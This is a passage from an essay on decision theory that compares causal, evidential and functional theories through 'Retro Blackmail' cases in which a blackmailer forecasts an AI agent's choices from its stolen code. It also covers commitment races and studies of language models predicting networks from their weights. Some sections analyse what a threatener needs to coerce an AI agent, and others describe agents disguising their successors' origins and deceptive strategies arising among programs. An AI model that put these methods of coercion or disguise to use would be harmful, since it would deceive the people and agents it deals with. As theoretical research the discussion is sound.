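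Soares objected that even this date isn't always early enough. Backdating works when two parties resemble each other because of an earlier event, such as the copying of a program, since the agent can ask what it would have committed to before that event. But two programs could resemble each other without any such event. Soares imagines two alien species that build AIs soon after the universe begins, too far apart for a signal to pass between them. The AIs spread through space, meet in the middle and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. No earlier commitment by one AI could have affected the other, so both defect under the backdated rule, even if they reason in exactly the same way.

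The participant thought defecting was the right answer, and guessed that the logical connection between any two people alive today would be negligible in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. But the participant also agreed that an AI should cooperate if it discovered that its opponent happened to have identical code. The backdated rule might allow this when each AI can inspect the other, because an early commitment to cooperate with identical programs would then affect what the opponent sees. Without inspection, the commitment has no effect on the opponent, so the rule gives no reason to cooperate.

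A blackmailer could be in the position of Soares's aliens if she had never seen the agent's code or anything derived from it, but had worked out from general principles how machines of its kind respond to threats. No commitment by the agent, however early, would have affected her prediction, so under the backdated rule the agent would pay. The rule protects the agent from thieves who have old copies of its code, but not from someone who can predict its behavior well enough from theory.

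A causal theorist would object to the patch much sooner. The agent never had the magical opportunity, and if the threat is already on its way, honouring a commitment it never made costs it another $50 million. She would also agree with the participant that the alien AIs should defect, so she wouldn't count Soares's example against the patch.

Soares meant the aliens to show that an agent has to consider what its algorithm's choice logically affects, even where no causal chain connects the two places. Soares didn't offer them as a realistic case, and added that most people agree about how an ideal agent should act in such cases and that the difficult part is turning the philosophy into mathematics.

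## Should the agent treat the forecast as depending on its own code?

A causal reasoner can imagine committing itself before anyone wrote the stolen code, but it will still pay a blackmailer who predicted its behaviour from theory alone. Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) hold that Monday's forecast depends on Tuesday's choice even without a causal link, because the same computation determines both, and that the agent should choose accordingly.

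### One computation in two places

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If you see 7336 on one, you can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, because both answers depend on the same sum, although neither calculator affects the other. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that match is accidental, because the second would still be pink if the owner of the first had bought a green one.

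Two events depend logically on an algorithm when its output fixes both. Yudkowsky and Soares use a wider term, "subjunctive dependence", which also covers ordinary causal dependence. In Retro Blackmail, the original code decides on Tuesday whether to rewrite itself as a refuser. The blackmailer predicted that decision on Monday by working through the same code. If neither made a mistake, they got the same answer, so the original algorithm's output fixes both the forecast and the rewrite. Mistakes weaken this connection but don't remove it, just as a faulty display would weaken the connection between two calculators working out the same sum.

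CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act in the causal graph, whereas FDT intervenes on the output of the agent's algorithm and traces the consequences to every place where someone computes or predicts that output.

If the programmers had put FDT into the original code, the agent would reason much like Soares and Fallenstein's imaginary agent that accepts the patch. It would consider its algorithm outputting "payer" and then "refuser", with the forecast changing to match each time, and would choose "refuser".

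This agent doesn't need to rewrite itself on Tuesday, because it would refuse on Thursday anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a case they call Mechanical Blackmail, in which the demand has already arrived. The blackmailer has started a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT agents and agents that follow evidential decision theory (EDT) both pay.

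An FDT agent that receives the letter considers what its algorithm should output in response to such a letter. If the output were "pay", the letter would come and the agent would lose $1,000. If the output were "refuse", the letter would almost certainly never have come. So the agent refuses. It accepts that the letter is real and uses it to identify which output it is choosing, but it doesn't hold the letter's arrival fixed when it compares paying with refusing.

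Whether the agent refuses depends on how often the blackmailer threatens refusers by mistake. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09 per cent of them, refusing costs $900 on average, and the agent refuses even though the letter in its hand proves that she has just made such a mistake. The agent pays once the error rate passes 0.1 per cent.

The answer depends on whose output the blackmailer forecast. Suppose the original code follows CDT, and on Tuesday an engineer replaces it with FDT, which the blackmailer didn't foresee. She made her forecast by working out what CDT would do, so it doesn't depend on what FDT outputs. The new agent would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so it pays. Installing FDT late therefore doesn't protect an agent from people who based their forecasts on its old code.

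### What the evidence recommends

EDT reaches a similar verdict on Tuesday by a different route. An EDT agent asks how much it should expect to lose given the news that it has rewritten itself, and how much given the news that it hasn't. Let *r* be the accuracy of the forecast, meaning the probability that it matches what the agent becomes. A payer then faces a threat with probability *r*, and a refuser with probability 1 − *r*. Refusing has the lower expected loss when

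150(1 − *r*) < 100*r*, that is, when *r* > 0.6.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Payer's expected loss ($ millions) | Refuser's expected loss ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

The blackmailer also needs to be more than 60 per cent sure of payment before a threat is worth making. The two figures are the same because she would gain what the agent would pay and lose as much as it would lose. However, she might be that sure only because most agents pay, without being good at predicting which ones will.

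An FDT agent accepts this calculation if her accuracy comes from working through its algorithm. CDT rejects it because *r* measures how well the forecast matches the act, and the act has no effect on the forecast. Even a CDT agent that is certain *r* is 0.99 assigns the same probability to a "refuse" forecast under both options.

EDT protects the agent only until the threat arrives. The agent then knows that the virus is out, so it expects to lose $150 million if it refuses and $100 million if it pays. It therefore pays, unless it rewrote itself on Tuesday.

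A blackmailer can exploit this by sending the agent a letter on Monday evening that truthfully says she has forecast payment. The EDT agent now expects the threat whatever it does on Tuesday, so it remains disposed to pay, and her forecast comes true. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT agents for paying to avoid information, and this agent would have been better off paying someone to intercept the letter. An FDT agent would refuse with or without the letter, so an honest and accurate blackmailer could never send it such a letter.

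What EDT recommends also depends on what the agent already believes about itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to choose badly, and would choose well only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. To that agent, choosing well would be evidence of damage. Similarly, an EDT agent that is nearly sure on Tuesday that it will stay a payer may think that only a stray particle could make it rewrite itself. The blackmailer can't have foreseen a stray particle, so the agent expects a rewrite to come with a "pay" forecast and a loss of $150 million, and it stays a payer. Her general accuracy of 0.99 doesn't change this, because it doesn't apply to rewrites caused by stray particles.

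### Choosing whole policies

Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent doesn't hold the demand fixed after seeing it, and it supposes that the forecast varies with its choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the first change alone would be enough.

A CDT agent could pick the policy with the best causal consequences, look up what that policy prescribes for its present situation, and do that. This works in Counterfactual Blackmail. The thief will read code that implements the policy, so a policy of refusing causes her to stay away, and the agent sticks to it even if a demand somehow arrives.

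In Retro Blackmail, an agent that compares policies still pays, because it treats the forecast as fixed even though it no longer treats the demand that way. The forecast comes from the original code, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that no causal counterfactual constructed after the agent came into existence changes that code. Comparing policies therefore gives the same figures that an ordinary CDT agent gets when it considers the rewrite.

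Barnett thinks a policy-based causal agent would refuse, and traces the disagreement to the date of the object the agent imagines changing. In Barnett's theory, the policy is the earliest physical object that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program, this might be a file or pseudocode on a napkin. The early universe doesn't count, even if it determined everything that followed, because it didn't implement the procedure.

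Barnett tests the proposal on a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. A professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent from it. Both agents' policies originate in that algorithm, so each twin can treat the other's move as an effect of its own policy, and both cooperate. If the professor instead writes only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to produce the same algorithm independently, both twins defect. Each twin's policy then originates in one student's design, which has no effect on the other student's agent. FDT agents would cooperate in both cases.

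By the same reasoning, an agent that follows Barnett's theory refuses to pay a blackmailer who used its code to make her forecast, but pays one who reconstructed its algorithm from scratch. Here is how an agent following each theory responds to our blackmailer when she forecasts accurately from the agent's original code, which contains that theory.

| Theory in the original code | On Tuesday | With a demand in hand and no rewrite |
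|---|---|---|
| CDT | Stays a payer | Pays |
| CDT choosing policies, according to Soares and Fallenstein | Stays a payer | Pays |
| CDT choosing policies, according to Barnett | Becomes a refuser | Refuses |
| EDT | Becomes a refuser | Pays |
| FDT | Is a refuser with or without the rewrite | Refuses |

The agents in the second and third rows both choose whole policies. They differ only in whether supposing a different policy also means supposing a different forecast, so any difference in their results comes from the kind of counterfactual they use.

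### The case for paying

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case in which you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer will keep it secret. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly. You are certain that you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't earn you a useful reputation. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because although people who refuse may seldom be blackmailed, you already have been and can no longer avoid it.

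A commenter objected that FDT agents would pay the dollar if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. Schwarz agreed, but his argument needs only one possible blackmailer who is reliable enough that FDT agents would refuse to pay.

In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. The blackmailed agent is in that position on Thursday, when it knows that paying will cost $100 million and refusing will cost $150 million. In Mechanical Blackmail, an FDT agent knowingly gives up $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000.

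The comments under Schwarz's post contain a smaller example. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back, and convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if she had found that FDT advises people to refuse such requests. If Fred follows FDT, he gives her the $9, because ending up with $11 is better than $10. But he already has the $20, and she can't take any of it without his agreement.

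FDT's supporters reply that their agents end up richer. Schwarz says that depends on which cases are counted. Among agents that have received the $100 million demand, those that pay do better by $50 million. Those that refuse come out ahead only if the count includes cases in which they never received a demand. Schwarz grants that an engineer deciding which agent to build should count those cases too, but says the best choice would depend on the environment. If someone were persecuting FDT agents, for example, it would be wise to build another kind.

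Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any theory's followers can be punished simply for following it, and they set those cases aside as unfair. They regard the blackmail case as fair because the blackmailer cares only whether the agent will pay, however it reaches that decision. Schwarz replies that causal theorists won't call Newcomb's problem fair, since the result depends partly on what is in the box, which the chooser can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness to settle the point. They mention someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. That person responds only to acts, but an FDT agent could never win.

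Schwarz also thinks that a CDT agent can resist blackmail if it has the right desires. For example, it might be vengeful enough that it would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit. In the $100 million case, an agent that disliked giving in as much as losing another $60 million would refuse on Thursday by ordinary causal reasoning, and anyone who read its code would know that it would refuse.

The remedy has limits. A CDT agent without the vengeful streak won't give itself one on Tuesday merely to resist Monday's blackmailer, because it would see that as a mistake for the same reason it rejects other ways of becoming a refuser. The programmers have to supply the streak and make it strong enough. If giving in feels like losing $60 million, a blackmailer who has read the code can ask for $89 million, and the agent will pay, since 89 + 60 is less than 150. A commenter objected more generally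 that this solution blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies.

All these arguments rest on the causal theorist's view that turning yourself into a refuser, like any other act, has only causal consequences. Becoming a refuser changes which program the machine will run from Tuesday onwards, but it doesn't change what the old program outputs, just as buying a new calculator doesn't change the sum of 6288 and 1048.

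Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a deterministic CDT agent has the same problem. Only one physical act is really open to it, yet it chooses by imagining others. If that counts as controlling the act, they say, an FDT agent controls its algorithm's output in the same sense. Schwarz denies that the cases are parallel. When you imagine taking one box, you imagine a possible event in which your decision function tells you to take one box, and nothing about that event contradicts mathematics. This reply seems right, and the earlier accounts of causal counterfactuals under determinism support it, since Lewis and Dorr both describe worlds that could have existed. An FDT agent's idea of control may be no stranger than a CDT agent's, but what it has to imagine is harder to make sense of.

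### If the algorithm had given another answer

Logic determines an algorithm's output for a given input. If the original code outputs "refuse", then supposing that it outputs "pay" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason this way when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, the agent could conclude both that paying would bring a threat and that it would not.

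Schwarz also worries that an agent that makes an impossible supposition while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, and that it is unclear how far the supposition extends. If FDT had given a different answer to this blackmailer, would it have given different answers to other people too?

Soares and Fallenstein tried to avoid these problems with a version of updateless decision theory that searches for proofs. They run it on Retro Blackmail, leaving out the agent's chance to rewrite itself to keep the example simple. The program lists the possible outcomes from best to worst: 0, −100 and −150. Starting with the best, it looks for a policy it can prove would lead to that outcome. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because payers get threatened. It refuses because it can prove that refusing leads to 0. The blackmailer's copy of the program would refuse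 too, so she would not make the threat.

The method can fail on a simpler program. Suppose a program could output "High", "Med" or "Low", worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code is a single line that always outputs "Low". It is easy to prove that the program never outputs "Med", and it then follows trivially that if it outputs "Med" it gets 3. The method can therefore recommend "Med" as the best choice. The proof-searching program avoids this error when reasoning about itself, because if it ever proved that it wouldn't choose some option, it would choose that option. Soares and Fallenstein don't regard this as a general account of what would have happened if a program had chosen differently, and say that no satisfactory one exists.

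Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent has a correct map of what depends on its output, just as CDT assumes a correct causal graph. They admit that their assumption is less secure, because Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical structure. They call the problem technical, not philosophical, and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. This comparison helps more with an agent that is still deliberating and doesn't know its own output than with one that has finished and wants to know what would have happened if its output had been different.

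Barnett and Schwarz ask why the agent can't suppose something possible, such as that it is a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent imagines running another function. But the blackmailer has studied the agent's actual function. To get the right forecast, the agent must imagine that she predicted as if the actual function behaved like the imagined one. It must therefore still suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have.

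How much the forecast depends on the agent's code is determined by how the blackmailer made it. If she ran the original code, or worked through it line by line, the forecast fairly clearly depends on it. If she relied on a rule of thumb, such as that trading programs from a certain firm usually pay, her forecast could still be right nine times in ten, but it wouldn't depend on this agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent would pay her. Most real forecasters would fall somewhere between these cases, with a rough model of the code and some general experience. An EDT agent needs only *r* to decide how to respond to them, but an FDT agent also needs to know how much of *r* comes from the forecaster having followed its reasoning, and FDT provides no agreed way to work that out.

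### Acts and agents

Another commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the cases in which FDT agents do worse are impossible with a perfect predictor and rare with a very good one. Schwarz conceded that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But Schwarz thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however those problems came about, and admits to having no proof that this test is the right one.

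In Retro Blackmail, the ranking depends on when the comparison begins, as Sjölander's scoring showed. Schwarz starts the comparison on Tuesday, after the forecast was made on Monday. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the threats that a theory's followers attract, so they start when the programmers write the code. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a decision theory by the individual acts it recommends or by the agents it recommends building.

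Programmers often don't have to choose between CDT and FDT. If they follow CDT and haven't finished the original code, they can see that writing an agent that refuses to pay will cause anyone who steals the code to forecast a refusal. They therefore write one, as programmers who follow FDT would. If they have already released a CDT agent, and can replace its code on Tuesday in a way the blackmailer hasn't foreseen, letting it pay her is the right choice under both theories. They would have to choose between the theories if the blackmailer had forecast their own decision about what to build.

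## What must a threatener know and do for this to work?

The blackmailer in Retro Blackmail forecasts perfectly and has a weapon she cannot call off. Anyone copying her scheme would need four things.

| What she needs | How the $100 million blackmailer gets it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original code, or a good model of it | She copies it on Monday | Her copy isn't the version that makes Tuesday's decision |
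| A forecast that reaches through the rewrite | She works out what CDT recommends on Tuesday | The agent learns something on Tuesday that changes its choice |
| A credible commitment | Once the virus is out, only payment stops it | The agent doubts that paying will stop it |
| A way to make the demand | She shows the agent that the virus is out | The agent mistakes her for someone who read its new code |

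The threatener can easily forecast what the agent will do if it has nothing to gain from new code, because it will keep its old code. The forecast is harder if the agent also expects blackmailers who will read whatever code it installs. The agent will then rewrite itself, and the threatener has to predict whether the new code will include an exception that pays people like her. That depends on how much the agent would lose by including the exception and how many people like her it expects, and the agent may not work this out until Tuesday.

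She must also show the agent where her forecast came from, because code with the clause pays only blackmailers whose threats were not influenced by the rewrite. A dated copy of the forecast, lodged with a notary on Monday, would help, but it wouldn't prove that she hadn't looked at the new code since then.

As for commitment, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that ransomware works better when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data. AI agents could make such promises easier to believe. But a promise may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives a threatener a reason to automate the whole scheme.

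### The 60 per cent threshold

The blackmailer's 60 per cent threshold comes from the $100 million she stands to gain and the $150 million she stands to lose. In general, if she demands *d* and a refusal costs her *c*, the probability she assigns to being paid must exceed *c*/(*c* + *d*). Asking for more lowers the threshold a little, but the agent won't pay more than the $150 million it stands to lose, so she needs to be at least 50 per cent sure as long as a refusal would cost her $150 million. Reducing her own loss can lower the threshold further. If the crash cost her only $25 million, she would need to be just 20 per cent sure of getting her $100 million.

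Small doubts compound, so if the threatener is 75 per cent sure what code the agent will install, and 75 per cent sure that such code would pay her, the probability that the agent installs that code and pays is only about 56 per cent.

A threatener who reads an agent's code poorly can make up for it if she knows how such agents usually behave. Suppose her method classifies payers and refusers equally accurately, and she threatens only the agents it classifies as payers. The table shows the share of payers in the population above which she makes money.

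| Accuracy of her method | Share of payers she needs |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 99% | 1.5% |

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) offers a general model of such partial knowledge. In its games, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. This distribution can range from certainty to no information. In the paper's experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. That result depends on both sides having some information about each other. The retro-blackmailer studies an old program that can no longer respond to her, so her extra knowledge needn't help the agent.

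### Predicting a system from its code or weights

Soares and Fallenstein's agent has source code that a researcher can read. Much of what a present-day AI system does depends instead on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training. A thief with the weights and enough computing power can run the system. However, a CDT agent that thinks it may be her simulation has a reason to refuse, so she might prefer to make her forecast without running the system.

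A threatener who reads an agent's code and assumes it follows the usual conventions will do well with typical agents but badly with one whose programmers did something unusual. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers, as text, with no means of running them. One network sorted photographs from a well-known collection into ten classes, and Claude correctly found a pattern in its weights that separated the vehicles from the animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude still found the grouping, but it was wrong about every pair of classes it tried to interpret, apparently because it relied on the collection's usual order.

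Ahmed's study doesn't refute an earlier report by Takehi and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the game a small network had learned to play. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in the arithmetic. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model that learned to work out a small network's output from its weights. It got stuck at 45 per cent when it had to combine several steps in one pass, which the study attributes to combining the steps, not to access to the weights. According to Ahmed, such models reach up to 99 per cent on small networks when ordinary code does the steps that involve no weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) separates computation from access in the same way for models without special training, by giving them a calculator. A blackmailer with a computer would have less trouble than the unaided results suggest.

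A threatener who can read a program's source code may still face deception. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict and classify programs' strategies from their code. When models wrote programs to play each other, some of the strategies that emerged were deceptive.

The retro-blackmailer also has to predict how the system will change. The nearest evidence is mixed and comes from ordinary training, which is only a loose analogy. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models forecast the results of training runs. When Claude Opus 5 was given the number of times each run would go through its data, its skill score on one set of runs fell from 0.565 to 0.007, because it predicted far more improvement than occurred. The same information helped GPT-5.6 Sol. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a related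 problem, in which training models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so one model partly described how it had behaved before the training.

The blackmailer's task is easier than any of these in one respect, because she only has to answer one yes-or-no question about an agent whose decision rule she knows. Even a much more capable agent that follows CDT still compares a $100 million loss with a $150 million one, and she can make the same comparison. But she may overlook an option, such as a way to disarm the virus.

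### Refusing anything below $9.99

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, Michael Cohen said he was more than 99 per cent confident that an aligned superintelligence following CDT would be good enough to secure humanity's future. Cohen knew that such an agent might replace itself, but trusted any successor to which it gave up power, and asked why people expected it to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a CDT agent would pass its weakness on to whatever it built.

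Yudkowsky granted that a CDT agent might be adequate for a first, limited task if it thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, wasn't superintelligent in every field, and wasn't free to modify itself. Otherwise, an agent following logical decision theory (LDT) could take nearly everything from it.

Yudkowsky's example was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If an LDT agent predictably refuses any share below $9.99, a CDT agent does best by offering $9.99 and keeping a cent.

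Cohen asked whether a CDT agent with no rivals yet could follow this reasoning and install something unexploitable before an adversary came along. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent predicts that the LDT agent will ignore the attempt and keep refusing less than $9.99 from any successor. The CDT agent doesn't think its choice of successor can change that refusal, so it builds one that gives in too.

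This requires the LDT agent to hold out whatever the successor would do. If it would accept $5 from a successor that never offered more, the CDT agent could secure the better deal by building one. But holding out against such a successor leaves the LDT agent with nothing when it could have had $5. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if 9.99*p* > 5, where *p* is now the LDT agent's probability that the successor gives in, so it must be slightly more than 50 per cent sure. It can be that sure if it knows that a CDT agent facing a bargainer that won't give in builds a successor that does. Like Monday's blackmailer, the LDT agent is relying on a forecast of what a CDT agent will build.

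Cohen doubted that an LDT agent could specify which agents it meant to treat this way. They couldn't be all the agents created after the first CDT agent, because a human who followed CDT had presumably already lived. Would a later LDT agent offer one cent to an LDT machine whose human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT? Cohen also disliked making so much depend on which program continues which, since copies of a program can branch.

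Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents should all tend to build. It is as well defined as CDT and as easy to exploit.

Cohen disagreed, saying that the successor could be almost anything, depending on the adversaries the CDT agent expected. If the LDT agent would deal fairly with some kind of agent that could be built before it arrived, the CDT agent would build that kind. If it would deal fairly with no such agent, then everything created since the first CDT agent was already in trouble. Yudkowsky did not reply to this. I think the dilemma shows that the LDT agent has to consider where a successor came from as well as what it would do.

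Linda Linsefors asked how it would find that out. A successor could pretend that it had always followed something like LDT, or leave its origins unclear. Nobody answered this either. A CDT agent would willingly give something up to hide its successor's history, because the disguise physically affects what others believe. Suppose the LDT agent would get an even split with a genuine LDT agent, but nothing if it held out for more. Then the disguise works as long as at least half of the agents that look like LDT agents are genuine. The disguise is less useful against a blackmailer who already has the original code and knows which trading program it became.

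Cohen's last objection was that a first, unbounded AI would prevent anything able to challenge it from being built. Cohen argued that even a more limited AI would have to do this to count as a success, so a better decision theory would add nothing. Cohen admitted that falling back on this argument would concede a good deal, and no one answered this objection either. It covers later rivals on Earth, but not a threatener who acts before the AI is dominant or lives beyond its reach.

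Besides these bargains, Yudkowsky gave another reason to study LDT. He argued that even programmers who planned to build a limited CDT agent should understand the more sophisticated theory, so that they would know which kinds of thinking to keep the agent away from.

### Threats aimed at ancestry

The table compares two blackmailers. One threatens every agent that a CDT agent built, regardless of how the built agent would respond. The other accurately forecasts that response from the original code.

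| Successor's result in $ millions | She threatens only if she forecasts payment | She threatens anything a CDT agent built |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | −100 | −100 |
| It refuses | 0 | −150 |

A causal decision-maker can't avoid a threat based on ancestry, whichever successor it chooses. An FDT successor would also give in, since refusing wouldn't make the threat any less likely.

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky proposed a test for whether a loss like this counts against a decision theory. A problem is "decision-determined" if the outcome depends on no fact about the agent except what it chooses, or would choose, in the decisions it faces. Newcomb's problem passes if the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Nozick's original version fails because its predictor also leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. Any problem in which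 a predictor punishes one theory's followers whatever they would choose also fails.

By this test, Retro Blackmail counts against CDT because the blackmailer considers only whether the agent will end up paying, while the threat based on ancestry does not count against it.

The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. A blackmailer who wants money cares about ancestry only if it helps her predict payment. If the successors of CDT agents began to refuse, she would lose $150 million each time and would soon choose other targets. But a CDT agent that expects her to threaten its successor regardless will build one that pays, which keeps her rule profitable. Yudkowsky warns that classifying a problem requires looking at the mechanism, not just at a record of who received what. Here that means asking whether she would keep threatening the successors if they stopped paying. If she would, out of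 spite or because she can't stop, we can learn nothing about CDT from their losses.

Causal theorists may want a stricter test, under which a problem is fair only if its outcome depends solely on what the agent has actually done. Yudkowsky calls such problems "action-determined" and agrees that no agent can outperform CDT on them. The objection to other problems is that decision-making exists to choose acts with good effects, so rewarding or punishing someone for a predicted decision is as arbitrary as rewarding a belief that the sky is green.

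Yudkowsky answers the charge of arbitrariness with Parfit's example of a driver who finds a stranded traveller in the desert. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and a grateful passenger would pay $100, so a selfish driver tries to judge who will pay. Neither the driver nor our blackmailer cares whether anyone is rational. That seems a good answer to the charge, though it doesn't show that the traveller should pay once safely home. Yudkowsky doesn't call CDT irrational, and says only that a CDT agent will prefer some other algorithm if it sees such a problem coming. Even that isn't true in plain Retro Blackmail, because on Tuesday the CDT agent would rather stay as it is.

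### When the better predictor gets less

A threatener may not need to out-think her target. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The AI follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about how the AI works but has heard that it predicts very well, and so writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1.

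The human can't simulate the AI, but wins $9 by relying on the AI's ability to predict what the human will do. The human only needs to know that the AI will choose the best response to whatever it predicts. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can hurt an agent, and here it hurts one that doesn't even follow CDT.

The human has to be fairly sure that the AI will give way. If the human can get $5 by writing 5, writing 9 is worth the risk only if the probability that the AI will give way is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. If the AI were known to write 5 whatever it foresaw, the human would get nothing for writing 9, so a sensible human would write 5.

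A blackmailer could use the same method. A CDT agent will pay if it sees that she has released the virus without making any forecast. She still needs to be more than 60 per cent sure beforehand that it will pay, but she can base that confidence on a general fact about CDT agents, without predicting every line of code this one will install.

### Races to commit

If whoever commits first can exploit those who respond, everyone has a reason to commit quickly. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could happen among agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls these agents "bullies", because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless protecting their reputation is worth more to them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and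 the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do it at once.

Who counts as first depends on what the agent knows when it chooses, not on the dates of the commitments. The agent gives way to any commitment it has learned about by then, even one the other party has yet to make. A blackmailer who commits herself on Friday can therefore still be first when the agent rewrites itself the Tuesday before, if the agent foresees what she will do and adapts to it. The agent would be safer if it settled on refusing before it thought about her at all, but it would then be choosing a permanent policy while knowing very little.

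In Kokotajlo's example of what can go wrong, two AIs each resolve early on to punish bullying. One counts any demand above a certain standard of fair division as bullying, and the other uses a slightly different standard. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. Kokotajlo responds to the objection that people seldom carry out such threats by arguing that an AI can commit itself just by altering its code, may be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about its reputation.

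Yudkowsky thought that sensible agents could avoid these races. If somebody demanded $6 of a $10 prize that he thought should be split evenly, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander would then get less on average than the $5 they would get by asking for a fair share.

The same idea works against a blackmailer who cares only about her average payoff. If the agent's original code leads it to pay with a probability just under 60 per cent, and she can tell, she has no incentive to threaten it. If she threatens it by mistake, the agent loses about $120 million on average, compared with $150 million if it always refused. But a CDT agent won't adopt this policy on Tuesday to deal with Monday's forecast, because $120 million is still more than the $100 million it would lose by paying.

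Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general theory, and said there had been little progress on the problem since 2009. In April 2025, a forum contributor proposed that agents should fix their own demands before examining anyone else's, and face limited penalties if the demands overlapped. Under this proposal, two agents who each claimed 51 per cent of a pie would each get 47 per cent instead of going to war.

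Within a week, the contributor had found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could do better by adding an exception for opponents who had made an extreme commitment before they could foresee the exception. Giving in to them seemingly wouldn't weaken deterrence, because the exception couldn't have encouraged them. Son-of-CDT gives in to Monday's blackmailer for much the same reason, except that it considers only whether the rewrite could have caused her threat.
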